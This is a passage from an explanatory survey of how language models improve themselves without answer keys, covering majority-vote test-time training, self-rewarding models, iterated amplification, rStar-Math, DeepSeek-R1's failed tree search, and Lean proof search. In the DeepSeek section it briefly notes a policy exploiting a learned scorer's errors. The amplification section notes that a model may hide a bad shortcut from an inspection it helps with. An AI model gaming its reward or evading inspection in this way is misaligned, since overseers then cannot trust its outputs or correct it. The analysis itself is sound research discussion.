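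A smaller model ended more than 20 points above its own original majority vote on another mathematics competition. This could not happen in the worked example, which treats every question separately. In a real network, learning from questions where the vote is right also changes the answers to others, so later votes can improve. Some of the gain may come from better habits in writing answers rather than better mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.9 per cent before training, with responses averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2 per cent and its responses averaged 624 tokens. It gained 17 points on the hardest problems, compared with 45 on the easiest.

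Zuo and colleagues also argue that training worked on the AIME, where the vote at first picked the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, because the wrong answers were widely scattered. Even when the vote is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and correctly earn 0, so 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. But a high percentage of correct rewards can be misleading. Suppose the winning answer is wrong and has 17 per cent of the samples, the right answer has 5 per cent, and other wrong answers make up the rest. Then 78 per cent of the rewards are correct, but the only answer that training makes more likely is wrong.

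Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window*, looked for such cases by following individual questions through training. On 44.5 per cent of questions across three models, the model could already answer correctly and continued to do so. On 21.6 per cent, it began with some ability and got worse. It learned to answer only 0.7 per cent from scratch.

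The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8 per cent of questions, compared with 0.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Yet Llama's average accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. If it had ended up getting all of the worsened questions wrong, its accuracy could have been at most 46.2 per cent. Either the model still answers some of those questions correctly part of the time, or the figures come from different points in training.

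On the Llama questions that got worse or stayed wrong, the right answer disappeared early. It won nearly 58 per cent of votes at the start of training and almost none by the last third. The same happens in the worked example. While the wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.3, the right answer sometimes wins a vote of 64 samples, and training then makes it more likely. If the probabilities drift to 0.5 and 0.2, the right answer wins only about one such vote in a thousand, and recovery becomes very unlikely.

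Lin and colleagues use how often the winning answer changes as a warning sign, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Their method weakens updates while the winner keeps changing, gives a small reward to runners-up with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips questions on which a contested vote has settled. Average accuracy across four tests was 29.2 per cent for Llama, compared with 24.1 per cent under ordinary TTRL, and 59.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B, compared with 57.6 per cent. The method keeps more answers as candidates but still has no way to identify the right one. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most later variants also rely on how often an answer occurs.

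### Models that grade their own responses

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays or advice. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, instead had the model grade its own responses. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading. Each further round had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
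2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each response from 0 to 5, three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. The best and worst responses form a pair, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The next round uses the updated model both to write answers and to grade them.

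With GPT-4 as the judge, the model after one round of self-grading beat its predecessor on 55.5 per cent of test prompts and lost on 11.7 per cent. After a second round, the new model beat the first-round model on 47.7 per cent and lost on 12.5 per cent. In a public test, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose over the two rounds from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues infer that training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

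Unlike a fixed reward model, the grader here can improve along with the writer. Yuan and colleagues report that the model did become a better grader, though they expect the effect to level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) carried on to a fourth round and added training in which the model judges its own judgements. These are the percentages of cases in which the model's grading agreed with human preferences:

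| Round | Self-rewarding | With judgement of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

Both versions of the grader agreed with people most often in the second round. The extra training raised that peak but didn't stop agreement from falling by round four. At least by this measure, the grader was no longer improving the data for the next round.

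### A guarantee about confidence

These results seem to conflict with a theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model, whose influence fades exponentially from round to round. Their model scores each response by its current log-probability, as in sharpening, and trains on n pairs of responses per round. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own most probable response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

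(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here κ₀ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model, so a large κ₀ means a poor start. The constant c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most probable response on any prompt in any round. The constant γ measures the gap between that response and the runner-up, again in the worst case. The term containing κ₀ shrinks as T grows.

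The theorem holds whether or not the most probable response is correct. A model that answers "7" to every question with complete certainty satisfies it, and so does the limit in the voting example, where 30 per cent of the answers are wrong. The proof shows that the model becomes self-consistent, but showing that its answers improve requires further evidence.

The result is weaker than it sounds, even as a statement about confidence. Since c is a lower bound over every round, including the start, no starting probability can be below c, and so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the term that remains. Suppose that every most probable response starts at 0.01 and none falls lower, so that c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 100. With n = 10,000, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.40 after one round, 0.26 after two and 0.22 after three. It never falls below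 0.20, so rounds after the first can at most halve it. A poor start also lowers c, and more rounds don't remove that effect from the bound.

The assumptions are demanding too. The class of models must contain the exact solution to the training objective, and both c and γ must stay above zero. For long texts, c can be extremely small. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. With n = 10,000, the bound then exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Fu and colleagues work out the details for linear models and leave transformers to future work.

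The theorem and the experiments are therefore compatible. Fu and colleagues point out that early gains followed by a plateau fit their formula. The collapse that Lin and colleagues observed also fits it, because a model that has converged on a wrong answer is as consistent as one that has converged on the right one.

### Iterated amplification

One way to bring in outside judgement without an answer key is to have a person direct the improvement step. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose this for tasks that are too complex for a person to perform or judge alone, such as designing a public transport system. Their method, iterated amplification, has three steps:

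1. A person receives a question and breaks it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The model trains to give the combined answer directly.

The improved model then helps with the next questions. At first the model's answers are random, so the person can answer only simple questions, and the model learns to answer those. With the model's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer in turn. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers, and generates most of the training data.

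Christiano and colleagues compare this with expert iteration, with the person and the copies in place of the tree search and the model in place of the apprentice. The main difference is that a search in Hex optimises an external objective, winning the game, whereas amplification has none. The way the person combines the copies' answers implicitly defines what counts as a good answer.

### Five tasks without an answer key

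The experiments used five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one, a table maps each of 64 items to another item, and the task is to find where an item ends up after k steps through the table, for k up to 63. The program can look up a single step. For 12 steps, it queries the model for the item reached after 6 steps, then for where that item leads after 6 more. The program can answer questions about 2 or 3 steps without the model. Questions about 4 to 7 steps rely on the model's answers for 2 or 3 steps, and four such doublings extend the range from 3 steps to 63.

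The other tasks were to evaluate chains of assignments to variables, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the label attached to a group of connected points, and find the shortest path between two points in a network. The model learned all five tasks, and was at most modestly slower to learn than a model trained on the true answers. It used about twice as much computation per question but needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to break questions up, compared with tens of millions of examples for training on true answers.

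In the shortest-path task, amplification closely resembles the earlier improvement steps. To find the first stop on a route, the program gets one candidate from the model and a second from either the model or a random choice of neighbouring point. It checks that both are directly reachable, then uses the model to estimate which is closer to the destination. The choice therefore relies on the learner's own value estimates, but the reachability check is external to the model.

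### Why errors need not build up over rounds

In the voting example, an early mistake can perpetuate itself because the vote depends only on the model. In amplification, by contrast, the program answers the simplest questions correctly without the model, so training keeps correcting errors at that level. Once the model answers those questions reliably, the training targets one level up become reliable too, and the same process repeats at each higher level.

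We can turn this into a bound. Suppose that each combined answer uses b answers from the model, that the program never makes a mistake, and that the trained model fails to match its target on at most a fraction e of the questions at every level. After enough rounds, the error rate at level d is at most

e(1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1)).

This limit doesn't grow with further rounds, but it grows quickly with depth. With b = 2 and five levels, as in the table task, it is 31e, so the final error rate is at most 3.1 per cent if e is 0.1 per cent, but could be as high as 31 per cent if e is 1 per cent. The experiments had the same pattern on a smaller scale. At each level, the combined system was slightly less accurate than the model was one level below, and the model was always less accurate than the system it imitated.

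Checks can keep the errors smaller than this. If the model's answers contradict each other, the program returns a question mark instead of a guess, which stops some mistakes from moving up a level. But this check catches only inconsistent answers, so it can miss a mistake that every copy makes.

### The main objections

The most serious doubt is whether people can break the questions that matter into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments provide no evidence on this, because a program broke up the tasks and every task had a known solution. They argue that the division need not be efficient, since a model can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10 per cent better than one. They also note that organisations often outperform individuals even though their members have conflicting interests, which copies of a model would not have. But unlike the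 members of an organisation, copies of one model all have the same gaps in their knowledge. Some judgements may also depend on seeing the whole problem at once, in which case combining the answers to smaller questions would not produce a good answer.

A second difficulty is that the training questions must include every smaller question that might come up, as well as the questions people care about. Christiano and colleagues could choose a suitable mixture in advance for their experiments. In a realistic task, the model's answers affect what the person asks next, so the mixture would change during training. The model that imitates the person faces the same problem and needs continual retraining.

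The trained model also needn't work the way the person did. It learns only the final answers and may reach them by a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because answering every smaller question separately can be very inefficient. But producing the targets by a careful procedure doesn't guarantee that the model follows one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person also inspects the model during training, using the model itself for help. The person may notice a bad shortcut, but the help comes from the same model that may be using it.

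## Tree search and proof search with language models

AlphaZero can search because the rules of a board game give it a short list of legal moves and a definite result. A mathematics problem with a known answer also has a definite result, but a model that solves it in writing has no list of legal moves. Several groups have still built tree searches over written reasoning and trained models on what the searches found. Reported results conflict on whether this works for ordinary mathematical text, but it works more reliably for formal proofs, where a program checks every step.

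### What changes when the moves are text

A language model writes one token at a time, often from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, whereas Go on a full-size board has at most 362 possible actions per turn. Two successive tokens from such a vocabulary allow more than ten billion combinations. The search in Hex could try every legal move at least once, but a search over text has to take its candidates from the policy. At each step of a solution, it can therefore miss a good option that the policy rarely proposes.

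The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. If each token is a step, a solution is thousands of steps long and most of the choices hardly matter. If a step is a whole solution, there is no tree, and the search reduces to best-of-n. Most systems use something in between, such as a sentence, a line of calculation or a command in a proof.

Half-finished reasoning is also hard to score. The obvious score is the chance that the current policy will reach the right answer from that point, and finishing the solution several times with the policy gives an estimate. But the policy may recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one, and the estimates are noisy. Suppose the policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time after one step and 50 per cent after another. With eight attempts from each, the better step has more successes only 56 per cent of the time. If the true rates are 90 and 10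 per cent, eight attempts almost always rank the steps correctly.

### rStar-Math

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a search around these difficulties for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each step is a short piece of reasoning with Python code that carries it out. The policy samples several candidates for the next step. The search runs each candidate's code together with the code from all earlier steps, discards the candidates whose code fails, and uses the UCT formula from plain MCTS to choose which of the others to follow.

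Code can run without errors and still be wrong, as when a step finds the area of a rectangle by adding its sides. The search therefore also uses the known answers to score completed solutions. A solution scores 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the search adds this score to the total of every step in the solution. A step that appears in three right solutions and one wrong one has an average score of 0.5.

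Guan and colleagues consider these averages too imprecise to use as exact scores, but reliable enough to separate good steps from bad ones. They therefore train a second model, the process preference model, to rank steps. For each point in a solution, they pair the two candidates with the highest averages with the two that have the lowest. The good candidates must lead to a right answer and the bad ones to a wrong answer. If r₊ and r₋ are the model's scores for the two steps in a pair, the loss is

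−log [1 / (1 + e^(r₋ − r₊))].

This loss falls as the good step's score rises relative to the bad one's. The model trains mostly on pairs where a few attempts are enough to show which step is better, and it doesn't have to reproduce a noisy average.

The loop ran for four rounds on 747,000 problems. In the first two, the search estimated a step's value only from the results of completed solutions. From the third round, the preference model gave each new step an initial score, which the results of completed solutions then adjusted. Every finished solution in the training data was still scored against the known answer, so an error in the preference model could make the search favor poor steps but couldn't make a wrong answer count as right.

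Guan and colleagues describe both models as built from scratch, without distillation from superior models, but a much larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct (236 billion parameters), ran the searches in the first round. The small policy began to learn from its own searches only in the second round.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 58.8 per cent on the MATH benchmark before training and without search. After training, and with a search over 64 solutions for each problem, it scored 90.0 per cent on MATH and solved 53.3 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 44.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview. Without search, the trained policy scored 69.6 per cent on MATH after the first round, then 73.6, 75.8 and 78.4 after the next three. Training therefore accounts for about 20 points of the improvement on MATH, and search at test time for most of the rest. As with AlphaGo Zero,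 search still found better answers than the policy alone, so the loop had not reached a fixed point.

Two ablations test the main design choices. In the first, a policy trained on solutions from the checked search scored 78.4 per cent on MATH, while one trained on the best of ordinary samples scored 73.4 per cent. The second compared scorers for the search at test time. The search reached 82.6 per cent with a scorer that rated only complete solutions, 88.2 with one trained to predict the step averages, and 89.4 with the preference model. Scoring individual steps therefore mattered much more than the choice between averages and preferences.

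### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt

In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed tree search among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on training models to reason at length. The tree search method was also modelled on AlphaZero. The model marked the steps of its reasoning with tags, and a value model trained in advance guided MCTS towards an answer. DeepSeek then trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting question-answer pairs and repeated the process.

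DeepSeek gives two reasons for the failure. The number of possible continuations was so large that DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, which could leave the model in a local optimum. The value model was also difficult to train. It influences every step of the search, so a poor one produces poor training data for the next value model. DeepSeek concludes that search with a value model trained in advance can help at test time, but that repeatedly improving a model through self-search remains a major challenge.

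DeepSeek also abandoned process reward models, which score individual steps. In general reasoning, it is hard to define where a step begins and ends or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The policy can also exploit a learned scorer's errors. DeepSeek instead used GRPO with simple rules that checked final answers and format. This raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent without tree search.

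### What could explain the disagreement

Both reports found that search helps at test time, but they reached different conclusions about whether repeated training on the results of search is worthwhile. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

Unlike DeepSeek's search, rStar-Math used a code check to remove some bad steps before they were scored, and its preference model only had to learn to rank steps. DeepSeek wanted a method for general reasoning, much of which can't be written as short pieces of Python.

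Guan and colleagues chose 7-billion-parameter models partly because a reliable average requires many attempts, and each attempt with a large model takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

*rStar-Math* and DeepSeek also judged success by different standards. *rStar-Math* compares its trained models with the models they started from, whereas DeepSeek already had a simpler method that worked very well. DeepSeek gives no figures for its tree search, so the search may have improved the model and still been a poor use of computing time. A model that reasons at length can also notice a mistake and backtrack within a single response, which leaves less for an external search to add.

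Small models may not need tree search to reach this level. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rStar-Math also started from, on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model averaged 55.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME with a single response per problem, slightly more than rStar-Math achieved by searching over 64 solutions. But those examples came from a far stronger model, so this result doesn't show how well a small model can teach itself without search. Testing that would require giving both methods the same starting model, problems and computing budget, which neither report does.

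### Formal proof and AlphaProof

Formal proof removes some of these difficulties. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. During a proof, Lean displays the proof state, which lists what remains to be proved and which facts are available. The user enters a command called a tactic, for example to rewrite an expression or apply a known theorem, and Lean returns either a new proof state or an error. When nothing remains to be proved, a small trusted part of the program checks the whole argument.

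A tactic is a natural unit for proof search, and Lean rejects invalid ones immediately. STaR would keep faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, but Lean would reject a proof with an invalid step. However, there are still unlimited possible tactics, and Lean doesn't indicate whether a valid one brings the proof closer to completion.

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in this setting. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. The search samples additional tactics at proof states it visits often. Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need proof, such as the two directions of an "if and only if". The search then values the state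 by its hardest part, because progress on the others is useless if that one fails.

AlphaProof needed far more formal problems for training than mathematicians have written. A language model therefore translated about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but these can still be useful for training because Lean checks a proof against the statement as written. Since a mistranslated statement may be false, AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so that false ones could also yield verified successes.

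For very hard problems, AlphaProof continued to learn at test time. A language model generated many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trained on these together with the original. It could learn from proofs of the easier variants before it could prove the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

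### How easier problems supply missing successes

An exact checker keeps wrong proofs out of the training data, but it can't add a correct proof that the policy never finds. Suppose a proof needs ten tactics in a row and the policy chooses each one correctly half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries, so 32 attempts will find a proof only 3 per cent of the time. If someone states the halfway point as a separate theorem, each half succeeds once in 32 tries, and 32 attempts will prove a given half 64 per cent of the time. Training on proofs of the halves then makes the policy more likely to find the whole proof.

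A tree search gains some of the same advantage by returning to promising intermediate states, but only if it can identify them. If the halfway point is stated as a separate theorem, the checker can confirm definitively when it has been proved.

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) made its training problems from written solutions. A model turned the solutions into outlines in Lean, usually with two to ten main steps and the details missing. Each step became a separate theorem, which gave 518,000 theorems, or 307,000 after removing trivial ones. An existing prover with 32 billion parameters then proved 145,000 of these. The rest, more than half of the 307,000, were either too hard for the prover or false.

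### OptProver and proofs in an unfamiliar subject

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, had to find successful proofs in mathematical optimisation, where their starting model was weak. That model, BFS-Prover-V2-7B, was trained mainly on competition problems. With one attempt each, it solved only 13.25 per cent of 400 optimisation problems on topics such as convex functions and the convergence of algorithms.

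Li and colleagues found that training a prover directly on correct textbook proofs made it worse. They translated a convex analysis textbook and a real analysis textbook into Lean, which gave them about 40,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic applied there. The textbook proofs used tactics in a different style, and the model learned to propose valid tactics that didn't help it finish a proof. Removing the proofs to which the model assigned the lowest probability reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

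Expert iteration worked much better. The prover searched for its own proofs of theorems from Lean's mathematical library and of nearly 7,000 translated exercises, then trained on those that Lean accepted. The textbook material remained part of the mixture. After two rounds, the prover solved more than twice as many problems with one attempt:

| Training | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 32 attempts |
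|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.25% | 32.00% |
| Expert iteration | 28.75% | 50.00% |
| Expert iteration and ordinary DPO | 31.00% | 52.00% |
| Expert iteration and the full preference method | 37.75% | 55.25% |

The first round brought by far the largest gain, and each later round added less. Li and colleagues suggest that the model soon learned to solve the easy and moderate problems, which left mostly those with long chains of dependent steps. Success within many attempts rose along with success on the first attempt, unlike in the GRPO run that Yue and colleagues studied. The starting model had much to learn about the new subject and had not seen the training problems before, which may explain the difference.

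The last two rows of the table add training on pairs of tactics. At each state on the path of a finished proof, the method prefers the tactic that led to the proof over alternatives that failed. Some of these alternatives were valid but led nowhere. For example, take the inequality

Σ (u log(u/v) − u + v) ≥ 0

for positive numbers u and v. Lean accepts a tactic that splits off the sum of the v terms. The model can easily prove that this sum is positive, but then has to prove that the rest is at least zero, which may be false. With a single term and u = v = 1, the rest is −1.

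Training against such tactics makes the search more efficient, but the labels are less certain than Lean's check of a proof, which never accepts an invalid one. The method counts a branch as a failure if it reaches no proof within the time limit, so it can wrongly reject branches that a longer search would have completed.

The size of a step also seems to matter. Provers that write a whole proof at once solved fewer than 20 per cent of the problems with 256 attempts, while the original step-by-step prover solved 32 per cent with 32 attempts. The attempt counts aren't directly comparable, because each step-by-step attempt is itself a search and can use more compute. But a step-by-step prover can respond to Lean's feedback, whereas a whole-proof attempt fails if one line is wrong. Li and colleagues expect this difference to matter most for unfamiliar definitions.

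### ProofOptimizer and proofs that get shorter

A model that proves every training theorem has nothing more to learn from correctness alone. Gu and colleagues instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs, since a correct proof can often still be made shorter. They started from the 145,000 proofs described above. In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean checked them. The training data included the shortest valid version if it was at least 20 per cent shorter than the original. The next round started from the shortened proofs.

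From the second round on, the model also trained on pairs that skipped intermediate versions of a proof. If one round shortened a proof from 100 tokens to 70 and the next shortened it to 50, the data included both the 70-to-50 pair and the 100-to-50 pair. No one had to supply examples of good simplification.

The tests used proofs by another model of problems from miniF2F, a collection of mostly competition mathematics, and PutnamBench, which covers a harder university competition. This table shows the average percentage by which the model shortened each proof:

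| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 17.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Round 1 | 33.4 | 67.0 | 5.2 | 22.5 |
| Round 2 | 45.1 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| Round 3 | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |

All three rounds improved every measure, although the gains on miniF2F shrank. Replacing the third round with reinforcement learning made single attempts much better but the best of 32 attempts worse, especially on PutnamBench. Gu and colleagues attribute the worse results to a loss of diversity. The PutnamBench proofs were about four times as long as those in the training data, which helps explain the smaller reductions there.

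The improvement step can also be repeated without training. At test time, the model wrote many shorter versions of a proof, and the shortest valid one became the input to the next round. Eight rounds cut the average length from 334 to 75 tokens on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench. Part of the reduction came from a larger search, because the last two rounds drew 1,024 samples per proof, compared with 64 in the first six.

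Lean guarantees that a shortened proof is still valid, but researchers still have to choose a good score for its other qualities, and length can be a poor one. Some of the shortened proofs replaced an efficient argument with a brief command that checked every case, and Lean took much longer to run them. When Gu and colleagues scored proofs by Lean's own measure of computing effort instead of length, these slow proofs disappeared from the miniF2F results, and the number of proofs that ran at least 50 per cent faster rose from 56 to 81 of 194.

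### Learning from a fixed expert

In the systems above, the model being trained finds most of its own examples, so its weaknesses limit what it can learn. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the examples from game-playing programs. A separate MuZero-style program was trained on each of four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, and then left unchanged, so the programs never learn from the language model.

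The experts played themselves from random openings, with 50 simulations per move. Another program turned the search records into short written explanations. A typical explanation gives the chosen move, a leading alternative and how each changes the board, sometimes with the opponent's reply. The program replayed every line under the game's rules and removed the illegal ones. The final set contained 15,600 examples, a fifth of which were factual questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

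The main training method was the on-policy self-distillation of Shenfeld and colleagues. The teacher was a frozen copy of the original model, given the expert's explanation instead of a demonstration. The expert chooses the moves, but the student writes the text it trains on, and the teacher is limited by how well the original model can use the explanation.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and 15 games that were not used in training:

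| Training | Mathematics | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 15% |
| Supervised training on the experts' explanations | 30.3% | 20% |
| Self-distillation with a simple rule-based player | 33.9% | 35% |
| Self-distillation with the search experts | 36.6% | 45% |

The rule-based player is the most informative control because it uses the same training method without search. It produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics, so the search experts account for at most 2.7. Those 2.7 points may not come from better moves, since the experts' explanations also compared alternatives. Some of the 9.8 points could come from practice at working through a problem and marking the final answer correctly, which a base model often does badly.

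The benefit also depended on the student model. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B rose from 48.3 to 51.4 per cent in mathematics, but the rule-based control reached 51.0. With thinking on, it scored 74.9 per cent before training and 75.0 after. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2 per cent. More varied games seemed to help Qwen3-4B-Base, as training on games with altered rules raised its mathematics score to 39.2 per cent in the same number of steps.

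Supervised training on the experts' text was completely independent of the student, using neither its responses nor its probabilities as targets, and did worst of the three methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. In separate runs with different evaluation settings, Molfetta and colleagues replaced the frozen teacher with one that slowly followed the student. With the other listed settings unchanged, this raised the mathematics average from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent. But lowering the learning rate and keeping the teacher frozen gave 34.5 per cent, so most of the gain may have come from gentler training.
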